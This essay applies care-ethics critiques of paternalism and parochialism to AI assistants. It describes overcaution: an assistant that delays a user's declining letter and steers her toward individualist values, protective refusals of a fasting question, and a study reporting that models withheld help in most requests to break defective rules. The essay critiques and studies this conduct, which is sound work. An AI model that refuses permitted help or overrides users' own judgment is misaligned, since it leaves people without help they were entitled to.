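# Paternalism and parochialism in care-based AI design

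## What do care theorists mean by paternalism and parochialism?

Care ethics is a moral theory that starts from people's dependence on one another and judges conduct by how well it notices and meets the needs of particular people. Care theorists themselves warn that care can become paternalistic or parochial. Carers are paternalistic when they substitute their own judgment for that of the person they are helping. They are parochial when they favour people close to them or treat their own group's standards as if they applied to everyone. These warnings grew out of thinking about mothers, nurses, charities and welfare offices. They now also apply to AI assistants, because some developers want their assistants to look after users.

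In January 2026, Anthropic published a "constitution" for its AI assistant, Claude, which refers to genuine care and to users' wellbeing, autonomy and dignity. *Who gets to define care in the age of AI?* (Green, 2026) cites this as a sign that technology companies are taking over the language of caregiving. Green suspects that some of this is "care-washing", a caring image laid over products that serve the company. Green also denies that AI systems care in the human sense, and repeats the point in a longer version of the argument, Green, Macaskill and Steffeney's *AI companies are adopting 'care language'*. That may well be right, but the warnings about paternalism and parochialism would still apply, because they concern who decides what a person needs, and a system can get that wrong whether or not it feels anything.

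Care theory dates from the early 1980s. Sander-Staudt, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Care Ethics*, traces it chiefly to the psychologist Carol Gilligan and the philosopher Nel Noddings. Gilligan was answering her mentor Lawrence Kohlberg, who measured moral maturity by how far people reasoned from universal principles and found that girls scored lower than boys. One of his test stories concerns a man named Heinz, who could save his sick wife by stealing an overpriced drug. A boy called Jake treats the story like a math problem in which life outranks property, so Heinz should steal the drug. A girl called Amy worries that Heinz would go to prison and leave his wife in more trouble, and she expects the druggist to help once somebody explains the situation. Gilligan argued that Amy was reasoning differently from Jake but no less maturely. Noddings then described caring from the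 carer's point of view. In her account, the carer receives the other person on that person's own terms and resists projecting herself onto them, so a carer who overrides those terms fails by care's own standard.

### Care as a practice

Joan Tronto, a political theorist, moved the discussion from feelings to work and power. In *Moral Boundaries*, Tronto (1993) uses a definition she wrote with Berenice Fisher, in which caring includes "everything that we do to maintain, continue, and repair our 'world'" in order to live in it as well as we can. This "world" includes bodies, selves and the environment. The definition does not confine care to a pair of people, such as a mother and child, and it leaves room for cultures to differ over what good care looks like. Critics have called it too broad because it seems to count nearly every human activity. Tronto does exclude seeking pleasure, making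 art and marketing a new product, though she allows that an activity can be partly care. She also usually reserves the word "care" for caring work done with a caring disposition, so an AI assistant may do a good deal of caring work without caring in this stricter sense.

Fisher and Tronto divide the process into four phases, and Tronto attaches a moral quality to each. One of her examples, providing meals for people with AIDS who have trouble getting about, illustrates all four. *Caring about* means noticing that such a person may be unable to shop or cook, which requires attentiveness. *Taking care of* means accepting that one can do something and organising it, by finding a supply of food, raising funds and recruiting volunteers, which requires responsibility. *Care-giving* is the direct work of bringing the meal, which requires competence. For Tronto, a school that assigns a willing teacher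 who knows no mathematics to teach mathematics has not cared for its pupils, however hard the teacher tries.

Care-receiving, the last phase, is the response of the person who gets the meal. Tronto includes it because carers have no other way to find out whether they have met the need. Until then, everyone has relied on the carers' idea of the problem, which may be wrong. Tronto imagines a recipient with limited mobility who would rather feed herself, although the volunteer could do it faster and has other people to visit. The volunteer sees that she needs food, but she also needs dignity. The quality that matches this phase is responsiveness, which Tronto defines as considering the other person's position as that person expresses it. This differs from imagining oneself in the other person's place, which assumes that the other person is much like oneself.

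Her later work adds a fifth phase, "caring with." *The Capacity to Care* (Kim, Li and colleagues, 2026), which applies the scheme to social media design, describes this phase as a condition on the whole process, requiring that both givers and receivers take part in deciding what care people need and how to provide it.

### The two dangers

In a short passage headed "Dangers of Care" near the end of her 1993 book (pp. 170–171), Tronto names two dangers, "paternalism or maternalism" and parochialism, and says that both arise from the nature of care itself. She then proposes to remedy them by tying care to justice and democratic procedure.

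People receive care because they have a need they cannot meet alone, and the carer often knows more about how to meet it. A nurse knows how to dress a wound, and a caseworker knows which form to file. Paternalism begins when the carer concludes from this that she is also the better judge of what the need is. The mistake is easy to miss because carers so often do know more about how to meet the need. But a volunteer can know how to provide a hot meal without knowing what the recipient needs.

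Other pressures strengthen the belief. People who attend to a problem begin to feel important to its solution. Tronto expects this most of those who have taken responsibility for the problem, because they come to feel that it belongs to them. She expects the inequality to become profound where a carer's career or sense of duty depends on being the one who helps. The receiver has little leverage. Tronto writes in an earlier chapter that if A needs care and B provides it, A is in B's power. A's dependence may be temporary, but the arrangement can outlast the need and leave A without a say in decisions that A could perfectly well make.

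Carers can become paternalistic without bad motives or even poor care in the technical sense, because competence, a quality Tronto demands of carers, starts the process. With an AI assistant, different parties carry out different phases of care, which affects where to look for the danger. The developer's staff decide what the assistant should treat as a need and how it should respond, which is the "taking care of" phase, and the assistant does the care-giving. Only people can feel proprietary about other people's problems, and here those people work at the company. The assistant can still apply their settled view of what users need in every conversation, even if nobody in the conversation feels superior.

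Parochialism begins with closeness. Care deals with the concrete and the local, so carers know their own relationships best, and those relationships come to seem the most important. Tronto thinks that picturing all care as a mother with her child makes this much worse, because a good mother is expected to be partial. A mother who gave her own child's needs no more weight than another child's would seem incompetent. In politics, the same picture gives people an excuse not to worry about starving children in Somalia when there are undernourished children at home. People with plenty can look after their own households, feel that they are caring people, and never ask whose needs go unmet. Tronto calls the wider pattern "privileged irresponsibility".

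Seventeen years later, Tronto (2010) restated both dangers in *Creating Caring Institutions*. In paternalism, carers assume that they know better than receivers what the receivers need. In parochialism, they come to prefer receivers who are closer to them. She then applied these "global, political concerns" to concrete relationships, where they become problems of power and particularity. A third concern is purpose, meaning an agreed account of what the care is for. She compares institutions with an idealised family, whose members know roughly what they owe one another and so don't need to discuss power. They also know one another's peculiarities, so care fits the person without anyone planning it. Nursing homes and hospitals have to work out both power and particularity deliberately.

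Paternalism translates easily from a carer's attitude into a question about who decides what the receiver needs and what the receiver can do about a wrong decision. Parochialism changes more than Tronto's one sentence suggests. In 1993 the trouble was too much attachment to particular people, but in 2010 she treats particularity as something that good care must have and that institutions tend to lose. She describes a frail woman with osteoporosis who refuses to enter assisted living because the places near her do not allow pets, and her life would be much poorer without her dog. The homes' standard way of treating residents leaves out what she cares about most, even though nobody there is playing favourites.

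An assistant with millions of users and no relatives seems unlikely to favor those closest to it, the danger that *Moral Boundaries* described in 1993, but it seems very likely to have the problem shown in the dog example.

### Two senses of parochialism

Parochialism has two meanings that should be kept apart. One is partiality, the tendency to treat the people closest to the carer as the most important. Tronto defines the word this way in both works, and this is also its usual meaning in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's account of the debate about Noddings. Noddings held that obligations to care are strongest towards people nearby and weaken with distance. Critics replied that this excuses comfortable carers from thinking about global poverty and invites cronyism. She later accepted a stronger duty to care about distant people, but still denied that anyone can care for everybody.

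Parochialism as imposed standards means treating one's own group's idea of a need, or of a good life, as valid for everyone. Tronto covers much of this idea, but under needs rather than parochialism. She writes in the passage on dangers that "needs are culturally determined", and earlier she rejects any purely abstract list of needs: everyone needs food, but what counts as an adequate meal depends on place and period. People therefore contest who gets to decide what someone needs, which Tronto calls "needs interpretation", a phrase she takes from the philosopher Nancy Fraser. She notes that powerful people can define needs in ways that suit them. Uma Narayan's account of how colonial rule was presented as good for the colonised also fits this wider sense of parochialism. The criticism that an assistant treats one country's idea of adulthood as everybody's deserves a hearing, but it differs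 from the one Tronto makes on those two pages.

Favoring one's own people and imposing one's own standards can each occur without the other. A father may put his own children first while knowing that other families eat, pray and marry differently. A relief agency may divide its supplies fairly among twenty camps but send all of them food that nobody there will eat. The agency's mistake resembles paternalism, and the two often occur together, but paternalism concerns whose judgment prevails, while imposed standards concern where the carer's judgment came from. Such standards can shape even advice that the listener is free to ignore.

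### What counts as paternalism, and which kind

Tronto describes how paternalism comes about. She does not give a test for telling whether a given act is paternalistic. The philosopher Gerald Dworkin does, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism*. On his analysis X acts paternalistically towards Y, by doing or omitting some act Z, when three conditions hold:

1. Z interferes with Y's liberty or autonomy.
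2. X acts without Y's consent.
3. X acts only because X believes that Z will improve Y's welfare, or in some way promote Y's interests, values or good.

Dworkin finds the interference condition the trickiest. Threats, lies and withholding information that someone has a right to have are clear cases. A harder case is a wife who hides her sleeping pills because her husband may be suicidal. She acts for his good and without his consent, but it is hard to say whether she has limited his liberty, because the pills are hers. The consent condition covers acts done without Y's consent, not only those done against it, so Y may not know that anything is happening. The word "only" in the last condition makes it hard to classify acts with mixed motives, as when a legislature passes a law to protect people from themselves but has other sufficient reasons for it.

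Dworkin's conditions require interference, which Tronto's account does not. A volunteer who is privately certain that she knows best but still hands over the fork has the attitude Tronto warns of, yet she has not interfered with anyone. Fewer cases meet Dworkin's conditions without fitting Tronto's account, because anyone who meets those conditions is acting on their own view of what is good for the other person.

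People who accept some paternalism disagree about how much to accept, and Dworkin uses several distinctions to sort their positions. Three of these distinctions matter here, and the examples are his.

| Kind | Grounds for interfering | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Soft | Only to make sure that a choice is informed and voluntary | Stopping a man at a damaged bridge until it is clear that he knows about the damage |
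| Hard | Sometimes even against an informed and voluntary choice | Holding him back although he knows and still wants to cross |
| Weak | The person's means would defeat the person's own ends | Making a driver who prefers safety to convenience wear a seatbelt |
| Strong | The ends themselves seem mistaken or irrational | Making a motorcyclist who prefers the wind in his hair wear a helmet |
| Welfare | The person's physical or psychological condition | Keeping swimmers off a beach that has no lifeguard |
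| Moral | The person's character | Stopping a prostitute from working, even with decent pay and protected health, because the work supposedly corrupts |

Writers easily confuse soft and weak paternalism. A soft paternalist asks whether a choice is really the person's own, while a weak paternalist asks whether it serves what the person wants. Suppose a driver values safety above convenience and knows the accident figures, but leaves his seat belt off because it is a nuisance. A weak paternalist may make him buckle up. A soft paternalist who has checked that he understands the risk has to let him drive without it, unless such laziness makes the choice not fully voluntary, which is arguable.

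### One exchange

Suppose a woman in Lagos, the eldest of four, has a job offer in Toronto. She tells an assistant that she has decided to stay because her parents need her at home, and asks for a polite letter declining the offer. The assistant warmly replies that she isn't responsible for meeting her parents' expectations and that she deserves a future of her own. It offers to help her plan a talk with them about boundaries, and suggests she take a few days to think before writing the letter.

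Postponing the letter is paternalistic because she did not consent to the delay and its only purpose is her own good. If the assistant had asked once whether the decision was hers and then written the letter, that would have been soft paternalism at most. It becomes hard paternalism if the assistant keeps holding back after she confirms. It is also strong, because the assistant accepts her means but disputes the weight she gives to her family. One could object that nobody has interfered with her liberty, since she can write the letter herself in ten minutes. That depends on what counts as interference, the trickiest of Dworkin's conditions for paternalism.

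The content of the reply is parochial because it imposes a standard on her, assuming that she needs a career abroad and that family duty is a pressure on her. The reply may also be slightly partial, since the person closest to an assistant is whoever is typing, and it treats the parents and the three younger children only as an obstacle.

The letter and the delay are invented, but there is evidence for the slant of the advice. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?*, put ten personal dilemmas to three leading assistants on behalf of users from ten countries. One dilemma was about an eldest child and a move abroad. On eight of the ten, including that one, the advice leaned further towards individual choice than local survey answers would predict, and the gap was widest for Nigeria. The assistants refused nothing, so the audit provides evidence about imposed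 standards but little about withheld help. Its measurements are also rough, because two other language models scored the replies and the survey item used for the eldest-child dilemma concerns obedience rather than emigration. Nor could a national average show what advice this woman needed. Another eldest daughter in Lagos might have written that she longed to go and could not say so at home, and most of the same reply would have been good care for her.

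## Are the two dangers built into care?

Even a kind and careful carer can guess wrongly about what someone wants. Tronto thinks paternalism and parochialism come from the nature of care, while other theorists see them as failures to care well. If these dangers are lapses, carers can avoid them by caring better, but if ordinary good care tends to produce them, something besides care has to keep them in check.

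Suppose a widower, Emil, lives with his daughter Nora, who loves him and watches him closely. When relatives come to lunch on Sundays, he goes quiet, and afterwards he sleeps for two hours. Nora remembers that he never liked crowds, decides that the lunches are too much for him, and asks the relatives to stay away for a while. When she tells Emil, he says it is probably for the best. But he went quiet because he can no longer follow the conversation at a noisy table, and he misses the lunches badly. He doesn't tell her this because he thinks Nora is the one who needs the rest.

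Nora has acted paternalistically by Gerald Dworkin's definition, but she also has most of the qualities that care theorists admire.

Kenofer (2022), in *Revisioning Care Ethics as a Critical Framework*, rejects arguments like the one that Nora was not really caring for Emil because real care includes finding out what the other person wants. He discusses such arguments mainly as a way of disowning colonial "care". He points out that a carer can attend closely to another person and still misread him because her picture of him is distorted. He also worries that counting only faultless conduct as care ignores what carers think they are doing, and might mean that very little care exists. Finally, he argues that an abstract idea of "true care" gives little guidance, but that defining it by particular practices makes people with other customs seem incapable of caring, which leads others to offer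 to educate them or take over.

A defender could avoid the dilemma by requiring only that carers ask the people they care for, whatever the carers' customs. But asking might not have prevented Nora's mistake, because Emil would have told her, truthfully, that the lunches tired him.

### Empathy and receptivity

In *The Ethics of Care and Empathy* (2007), Michael Slote tries to derive all of morality, including respect for autonomy, from empathic concern. He says, roughly, that we respect someone if and only if we show appropriate empathic concern in dealing with them. His main example of disrespect is a parent who lives through a child's successes and answers the child's own plans with "you don't really want to do that". This parent has plenty of feeling for the child but cannot tell the child's wishes from his own. A parent who takes a frightened child to the doctor is different because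 he can fully feel the child's fear and still decide to go. According to the book's review in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews*, Slote also counts making and acting on one's own decisions as part of a person's good, so anyone who cares about the person must also care about that.

On this account, most disrespectful interference shows a lack of empathy and therefore a lack of care. Nora does not fit this pattern, because she isn't living through Emil and the weariness she feels in him is real. Slote could say that someone with fully developed empathy would also have noticed his trouble hearing. But then "fully developed" has to include being right, and Nora can't tell by introspection whether her empathy meets that standard.

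Slote also does not think that empathy rules out paternalism. He accepts that someone could empathise completely with a motorcyclist's wish to ride without a helmet and still make him wear one. He considers adding a condition that the person would some day accept the intervention, as a grown child accepts having been taken to the doctor. The motorcyclist would never accept it, but Slote leaves the matter open because he suspects that a loving parent might stop a grown child from riding without a helmet and might be right to put up with the resentment. The extra condition would do little to protect Emil anyway, since he seemed to accept what Nora had done.

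In Slote, Noddings and colleagues' *A symposium on Michael Slote's The Ethics of Care and Empathy* (2010), the philosopher John Cottingham objects that respect does not depend on empathy, since it means letting people pursue their projects even when we cannot empathize with them. Slote answers, in *Reply to Noddings, Cottingham, Driver, and Baier* (2010), that people overrate this sort of tolerance and that respect involves listening to those who disagree with us. Cottingham's rule does better at first, because it would have made Nora leave the lunches alone however sure she felt. But it would also have left Emil sitting silently at the table. He needed someone to find out about his hearing, which tolerance doesn't require.

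Noddings relies on a kind of attention in which the carer listens without a goal of her own, feels something of what the other person feels, and puts her own projects aside for a time to help with the needs that person has expressed. In her contribution to the symposium, she notes that this can go wrong when people think they already know another person's mind. They can go over his words, find their first opinion confirmed, and mistake the result for accurate empathy. As a corrective, she uses an example from the novelist and philosopher Iris Murdoch, in which a woman suspects herself of snobbery and jealousy and resolves to look again at her daughter-in-law.

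Noddings, however, asks for this effort mainly with people outside the carer's own circle, because she thinks it usually comes almost automatically with family and close friends, and Nora's mistake happened inside the family. Kenofer observes that closeness can make a carer presumptuous, and Nora had years of evidence that her father disliked crowds. Noddings also holds that caring is complete only when the cared-for person responds to it, and Emil did respond, by patting Nora's hand.

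Sarah Hoagland's objection to Noddings helps to explain Emil's reply. According to *Caring Democracies* (2021), Hoagland argues that unequal relationships are a poor model for ethics. Good parents and teachers try to end the inequality by making the child or pupil independent. In Noddings's model, the carer stays dominant and chooses what is good for the other, who becomes a dependant. Emil lives in Nora's care and doesn't want to be a burden, so she can learn little from his reply about what he wants. Hoagland's point doesn't offer them a remedy, though. Emil may always depend on his daughter, so they need a way to manage an inequality they can't remove.

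Wilson (1988) argues in *Is a "Feminine" Ethic Enough?* that receptive attention matters, but that an ethics focused almost entirely on it will not lead to a moral society if people practise it under patriarchy. An attentive listener will hear very little from someone who has learned not to ask for things. Uma Narayan doubts that either sympathy or reason alone can correct an ideology that presents domination as help.

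### Intervening under guidelines

In a 1995 book on the caring life, John Kultgen defends some paternalism, which he calls "parentalism" to avoid the patriarchal sound of the usual word. He agrees that thoughtless care turns into illegitimate intrusion, but he would rather regulate intervention than rule it out. He regards autonomy as a basic good but not the only one. He thinks carers must sometimes step in to prevent grave harm or provide important benefits, and that they therefore need guidelines.

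A threshold of grave harm would have stopped Nora whether or not she read Emil correctly, because a tiring lunch does not reach it. That is an advantage over empathy and receptivity, which depend on her reading him correctly. But the protection weakens as the stakes rise. If Nora wrongly believed that Emil meant to stop taking his heart medicine, the same guideline might permit her to act on that belief. The provision for important benefits also leaves much to the carer's judgment.

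Carers may feel most entitled to intervene when a choice contradicts what the person has always said. *Caring, minimal autonomy, and the limits of liberalism* discusses a patient named Lazaroff who, in the surgeon Atul Gawande's view, "chose badly" and against his own professed values. The chapter warns against treating such choices as failures of autonomy, since people can act against their values and still be deciding for themselves. Emil, for example, may want a crowd on Sundays even though he said for forty years that he hated crowds.

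Some writers hope a close relationship can justify interventions that a stranger may not make. Specker Sullivan and Niker (2018), in *Relational Autonomy, Paternalism, and Maternalism*, argue that certain interventions between people are not paternalistic once we understand autonomy as dependent on relationships. They call these "maternalism", a word Tronto uses for the danger itself. If the defence rests on how well the intervener knows the other person, Nora's case is a problem for it, because she knew Emil better than anyone and was still wrong.

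Michael Barnett, whose work Kenofer discusses, goes further than Kultgen and finds some paternalism in all compassion. He asks whether an occasional paternalistic act is worse than indifference. Kenofer rejects the choice between paternalism and indifference, and Nora's case supports him, since she could have loved her father just as much and left the invitations to him. For Kenofer, paternalism means exerting control over someone through one's relationship with them. It may occasionally be the least bad option, but the carer should not then describe it as good care.

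Both sides of the original dispute are partly right about paternalism. Nora failed by care's own standard, because Emil's need went unmet. Yet her failure came from closeness, attention and a willingness to take responsibility, all of which good care requires. Telling her to care more would probably have made her more protective.

### Partiality is harder to call a lapse

Slote and Noddings are somewhat suspicious of paternalism, but they defend a good deal of partiality. Slote holds that we have stronger obligations to people whose trouble we can see, because a person with normally developed empathy responds more strongly to them. Noddings also thinks that distance matters. She would separate individual obligations from collective ones, because an individual facing a pile of charity appeals soon becomes helpless.

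It is hard to know which partialities to keep. Empathy can also vary with race, but Slote attributes racial favouritism to social and family influences rather than nature. The Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews critic asks why our weaker response to distant people could not have the same source. If it does, we need more than empathy to justify correcting one and accepting the other. The critic adds that caring about exploited people is different from judging that they have suffered an injustice. This seems right, and it supports Tronto's view that care needs a theory of justice alongside it.

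Nora was thinking about her father, Emil, and never considered his sister, who lives alone and had no other company on Sundays. We can't attribute this to a lack of care for Emil. Somebody had to ask what was fair to the rest of the family.

### Who interprets the needs?

Tronto's remedy therefore has two parts, justice and democracy. *What's Gender Got to Do with It?*, Menkel-Meadow's review of *Moral Boundaries*, lists questions of justice that arise once people treat care as political: how a society values and pays for care, whose needs it meets, and how far its care reaches across distance and class. Menkel-Meadow does not think Tronto satisfactorily answers how to deal with the inequality and paternalism of caring relationships. Tronto's later *Democratic Caring and Global Responsibilities for Care* (2013) is more specific, defining democracy as giving people a voice in how a society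 allocates responsibilities for care. It treats freedom as the absence of domination in decisions about care, which is more than being able to choose among services.

Decisions about care depend on prior decisions about need, and Nancy Fraser argues in *Unruly Practices* (1989) that these are political too. Nearly everyone accepts that homeless people in a cold climate need shelter, but people disagree about whether that means permission to sleep beside a warm air vent, a bed in a hostel, or a permanent home. Fraser distinguishes struggles over whether a need is a public matter at all, over who has the power to define it and so to say what would satisfy it, and over whether anyone will provide for it. A welfare office that discusses only provision has already decided that the need is a public matter and who gets to define it.

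Fraser's account of shelters for battered women shows how people receiving care can lose some of their say in defining their own needs. The feminist activists who set up the shelters treated battering as a political problem and encouraged residents to see it that way. As public funding arrived, professional social workers took on more of the work and the residents became clients. Staff increasingly described the women's needs in psychological terms, such as low self-esteem. The women still received help, but they had less say in what it was for.

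Two of Tronto's seven warning signs of bad institutional care concern this power. One is that an organisation takes needs as given. Tronto considers who might have the authority to determine needs. People can usually speak for themselves, but some needs call for professional knowledge, and professionals may have agendas of their own. Impartial observers could also decide, or philosophers such as Martha Nussbaum who offer accounts of basic human needs. Tronto gives none of them final authority. She concludes that an institution that presumes needs are fixed will probably be mistaken, and will do harm in trying to meet them.

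The other sign is that an organisation keeps care receivers from making judgments on the grounds that they lack expertise. Anita Silvers and other writers on disability have criticised the common assumption that someone who depends on help must be incompetent. Tronto notes that people speak to wheelchair users as if they were children. When experts plan the care and less skilled workers carry it out, nobody has the job of listening to the receiver, and staff are likely to treat her suggestions as resistance.

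Tronto argues that every caring institution in a democratic society, including the family, needs an explicit place where people can argue over needs. A satisfaction survey would not be enough, because it treats the patient as a well-informed customer. Tronto mentions one nursing questionnaire that only the patient could fill in, although relatives might have noticed things the patient had not. In her own example, a home aide may have stolen money from a frail woman, or the woman may have mislaid it. Tronto wants aides to meet during paid hours, compare such problems and have some influence over the rules they work under. This proposal is sensible, but it doesn't say how the woman herself would be heard.

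In Emil's house, the place could be a monthly conversation that includes his sister and a visiting nurse. His sister might mention that he talks happily when she sits on his right, and the nurse might then test his hearing. Nora's attention or a direct question to Emil might not have brought this out. He might still defer to his daughter, and Tronto concedes that discussion can fail and that others may manipulate or distort the needs less advantaged people express. In *When Care and Violence Converge*, Clifford (2013) raises the deeper doubt that human needs are hard to know because, in Judith Butler's view, people are partly opaque. The conversation therefore has to be regular, so that the family can revise what it decided last time.

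This remedy works better against paternalism than against parochialism, because a group can argue fairly among its members and still ignore everyone else. Tronto's 2013 paper gives the example of wealthy democracies that rely on migrant care workers, who have no vote and whose own countries lose their labour. She proposes citizenship for anyone in a relationship of care with a citizen, but admits that for now the idea will do little more than start a discussion.

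## When is an assistant's refusal to help paternalistic?

Nora changed her father's Sundays by asking the relatives to stay away. An assistant that refuses a request seems to do less, because it leaves the user's life as it was. Suppose Ines, a healthy adult, asks an assistant how to fast safely for five days on water alone. The assistant says that it can't help with long fasts and that she should see a doctor. She can still fast if she wants to. Gerald Dworkin defines paternalism as interfering with someone without their consent and only for their own good. If nobody has interfered with Ines, the refusal is not paternalistic by his definition.

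A refusal is protective when its motive is the user's own good, rather than preventing harm to others, complying with the law or serving the developer's interests. Developers rarely have only one motive. Whether a protective refusal is also paternalistic depends mostly on what counts as interference.

### Help that nobody owes

Consent is the easiest question to settle. Ines asked for a method and did not ask anyone to decide whether she should fast. Groll (2018) points out in *Paternalism and Rights* that people sometimes authorise others to look after their good. A professor who makes students hand in drafts for their own benefit is not being paternalistic, because students let a professor arrange a course partly with their good in mind. Someone who signs up for a weight-loss coaching app has perhaps given similar permission. But Ines opened a general assistant, and it would be a stretch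 to find that kind of permission in the terms of service.

It is harder to show that a refusal interferes with the user. Dworkin's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a father who doubts that one of his children can manage money, so he leaves that child's share to a sibling with instructions to spend it in the first child's interests. The child had no legal claim to the money, and Dworkin sees no apparent interference with the child's liberty or, on most conceptions, autonomy. Ines has no general right to a company's help either, so by this reasoning the company doesn't appear to interfere with her by withholding it.

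Groll tests the idea with a pair of cases. Fatima is losing her hearing because she goes to loud concerts and ignores her doctors' advice to wear earplugs. In one case, her friend Rob hides her car keys to keep her from a show. In the other, she can get there only in Rob's car, which she would take without permission, so he hides his own keys. Rob violates no property right in the second case, but many people would still call him paternalistic. Groll agrees, and explains the wrong by saying that each competent adult has a right to be the only person who acts solely or overridingly for that adult's good. On this view, a protective refusal wrongs Ines to some degree even though nobody owed her an answer. Groll does not treat the right as absolute, and concedes that a full defence would have to explain where it comes from.

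What the assistant withholds also matters. If it had refused the woman in Lagos, she would have had a little more work, writing the letter herself, and her decision would have stood. Ines asked for information, and without it she has to decide whether to fast, and perhaps go ahead, knowing less. A patient has a right to her own diagnosis, so Dworkin would count withholding it as interference, but Ines has no similar right to general facts about fasting. Still, a company that sells its assistant as a source of answers on nearly everything has given her more reason to expect an answer than a stranger would have given her.

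Cholbi's (2016) argument in *Paternalism and our Rational Powers* relies less on such a right. Someone who withholds information doesn't interfere with the other person's reasoning, but does so in order to get the outcome they want. Cholbi sees no basis for treating this differently from an active attempt to guide someone's choice. So a company that withholds instructions expecting Ines to give up the fast is trying to steer her. If she fasts anyway, she will do so without having read when to stop.

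The same refusal can affect one user much more than another. If Ines can ring a doctor that afternoon, she has lost a few minutes. If she has no doctor and can't easily find good guidance in a language she reads, the refusal may determine how much she knows when she starts. The assistant usually can't tell which situation she is in. Having alternatives affects how much a refusal limits someone's freedom, but it doesn't change the motive for refusing. Users also have fewer alternatives if the main developers adopt similar rules, because other assistants will then give the same reply.

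### Substituting one's judgment

In 2000 the philosopher Seana Shiffrin proposed a definition that avoids most of this difficulty. As Groll quotes it, A behaves paternalistically towards B, by acting or by failing to act, when four things are true:

1. A aims to affect B or B's "sphere of legitimate agency".
2. A substitutes A's judgment or agency for B's.
3. The matter concerns B's own interests or properly lies within B's control.
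4. A does this because A regards A's judgment or agency as in some respect better than B's on that matter.

On Shiffrin's account, A can treat B paternalistically without limiting B's liberty or even caring about B's welfare. A can also do this while staying within A's own rights. Her account therefore covers Rob and his own keys, and a company whose assistant turns Ines away because the staff think they know better than she does whether she should fast.

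On the same account, some refusals are not paternalistic, because a person can decline to help for reasons of her own. Shiffrin was defending courts that decline to enforce grossly unfair contracts. Critics call this paternalistic because it seems to rescue people from bargains they chose. But a court can decline because it should not assist exploitation, and that reason does not depend on whether the weaker party is competent. Similarly, Groll allows that Rob's refusal may not be straightforwardly paternalistic if Rob mainly wants to avoid being implicated in Fatima's harming herself.

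This allowance could excuse almost any refusal, since a company can always say that it would rather not be involved. A company that doesn't want to be involved in Ines's harm is also already assuming that she will come to harm. If the assistant would also refuse a physician who had planned her own fast with full knowledge of the risks, the company may well have its own objection to taking part, but if it would help the physician, it probably refused Ines because the company doubts her.

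The political philosopher Jonathan Quong places that kind of doubt at the core of paternalism. He thinks paternalism is wrong because it involves a negative judgment about someone's ability to advance their own interests, and treating a competent adult this way denies them the standing of an equal. Van Oosterum (2024), in *Paternalism and Exclusion*, discusses Quong's example of someone who asks a friend for a loan. The friend, like the company, has no obligation to help, but is sure the borrower will use the money to make himself worse off, perhaps by buying drugs.

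Quong, unlike Shiffrin, thinks the refuser doesn't have to feel superior, because one can doubt another person's willpower without thinking one's own is any stronger. Cholbi replies that the refuser still believes herself better placed to get the other person to his goal. Quong's version seems to fit AI developers better. On that view, the staff need only think that people who ask about five-day fasts can't be trusted to do them well, not that they themselves would fast more sensibly than Ines.

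A view that locates the wrong in a judgment has trouble when the judgment is correct, and the friend may know exactly where the money will go. On van Oosterum's account of his view, David Enoch thinks the wrong lies in acting on such a belief, not in holding it, since the borrower can ask what business it is of the lender's. Van Oosterum doubts that a person's autonomy can exclude their welfare as a reason in this way. In a case adapted from Richard Arneson, a competent young man called Tom wants to kill himself over a passing disappointment and knows he will probably change his mind. Van Oosterum thinks it is right to stop him, and prefers to weigh welfare against autonomy in each case. This seems more workable for an assistant, which has to treat Tom's message differently from Ines's, but it means that showing that a refusal is paternalistic is not enough to show that it was wrong.

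A developer also usually judges users as a group. Dworkin calls paternalism "impure" when the people interfered with include more than the people protected. Suppose a company refuses all questions about long fasts because some of the people who ask have eating disorders. The rule denies Ines help in order to protect them. She may reasonably resent this, but the rule doesn't imply that she in particular can't run her own life.

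### Reasons for refusing

Developers have at least five kinds of reason for making an assistant refuse, and small changes to Ines's request bring out each of them.

| Reason | How it might arise | Is the refusal paternalistic? |
|---|---|---|
| The user's own good | Ines might faint or make an illness worse | Yes, if the company doubts her judgment; on Dworkin's definition, only if withholding the answer also interferes with her |
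| Harm to others | She wants to put her eight-year-old son on the fast | No, as far as she is concerned |
| Law and liability | A court might treat the plan as medical advice | No, though the law itself may have a paternalistic purpose |
| The developer's reputation | A newspaper might report that a user collapsed | No |
| The assistant's lack of competence | The assistant can't work out how a fast would affect her medication | No, if the doubt is about the answer and not about her |

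In practice, these reasons often appear together. OpenAI publishes a Model Spec describing how it wants its models to behave, and *Sharing the latest Model Spec* said that one earlier version was meant to cover every reason for which models should refuse. In the October 2025 version, OpenAI (2025) listed among its goals preventing its models from "causing serious harm to users or others" and protecting the company from legal and reputational harm. The first of these goals combines preventing harm to users, which may be paternalistic, with preventing harm to others, which isn't. Harm to users also includes two different cases. A model that gives Ines a wrong figure has harmed her through a faulty product, and preventing that is ordinary quality control, whereas a model that gives her correct instructions for something risky has helped her do what she chose.

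A company that worries about Ines but would have refused on legal grounds anyway doesn't meet Dworkin's condition that it act *only* for her good. Groll's wording, "only (or overridingly)", would catch more cases. A good test of the company's motive is whether it would still refuse if the danger to Ines remained but the law protected it from any claim. Imagining the request without the danger would remove the liability too, because she could sue only if she were hurt. Outsiders can seldom find out what the company would do without the threat of a claim, and its own staff may disagree.

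The reason an assistant gives for refusing may differ from the reason behind the rule. If the lawyers wanted the rule and the assistant tells Ines that it only wants her to be safe, the decision may not have been paternalistic, but the explanation is still condescending. This would be a small instance of what Green calls care-washing.

### Refusing on behalf of a rule

An assistant's refusal can fail a user badly without being meant for her good. *Blind Refusal* (Pattison, Manuali and Lazar, 2026) examines how models respond to requests for help breaking rules that don't deserve obedience. The researchers used a language model to write 1,290 requests, including control cases in which the rule was fair. In the others, the authority had no standing, the rule was unjust or absurd, someone had applied it unfairly, or the user had a good reason for an exception. One imagined user is a journalist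 under an authoritarian censor. The researchers sent the requests to 18 configurations of models from seven families and used another model to classify the replies.

The models withheld help in 75.4% of replies about the defective rules. Some of these replies were flat refusals, while others offered sympathy or legal channels but not the help the user had asked for. Many of the requests called for knowledge that could be dangerous in itself, but the models still withheld help in 59.6% of the cases that didn't involve such knowledge. They helped with only 4.2% of requests to evade fair rules, so they distinguished somewhat between fair and defective rules. Grok 4 was the most helpful with defective rules, at 58%, but it also helped a third of the users who wanted to evade fair ones.

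The replies discussed whether the rule deserved obedience in 57.5% of all cases with defective rules, and in 56.5% of those where the model withheld help. Pattison and colleagues conclude that the models can reason about a rule's legitimacy but that this reasoning does not change what they do. These figures probably overstate how often the models discussed legitimacy, since human checkers found that the model used to classify the replies was too quick to label them as doing so. The figures also include replies that considered the user's objection and disagreed with it.

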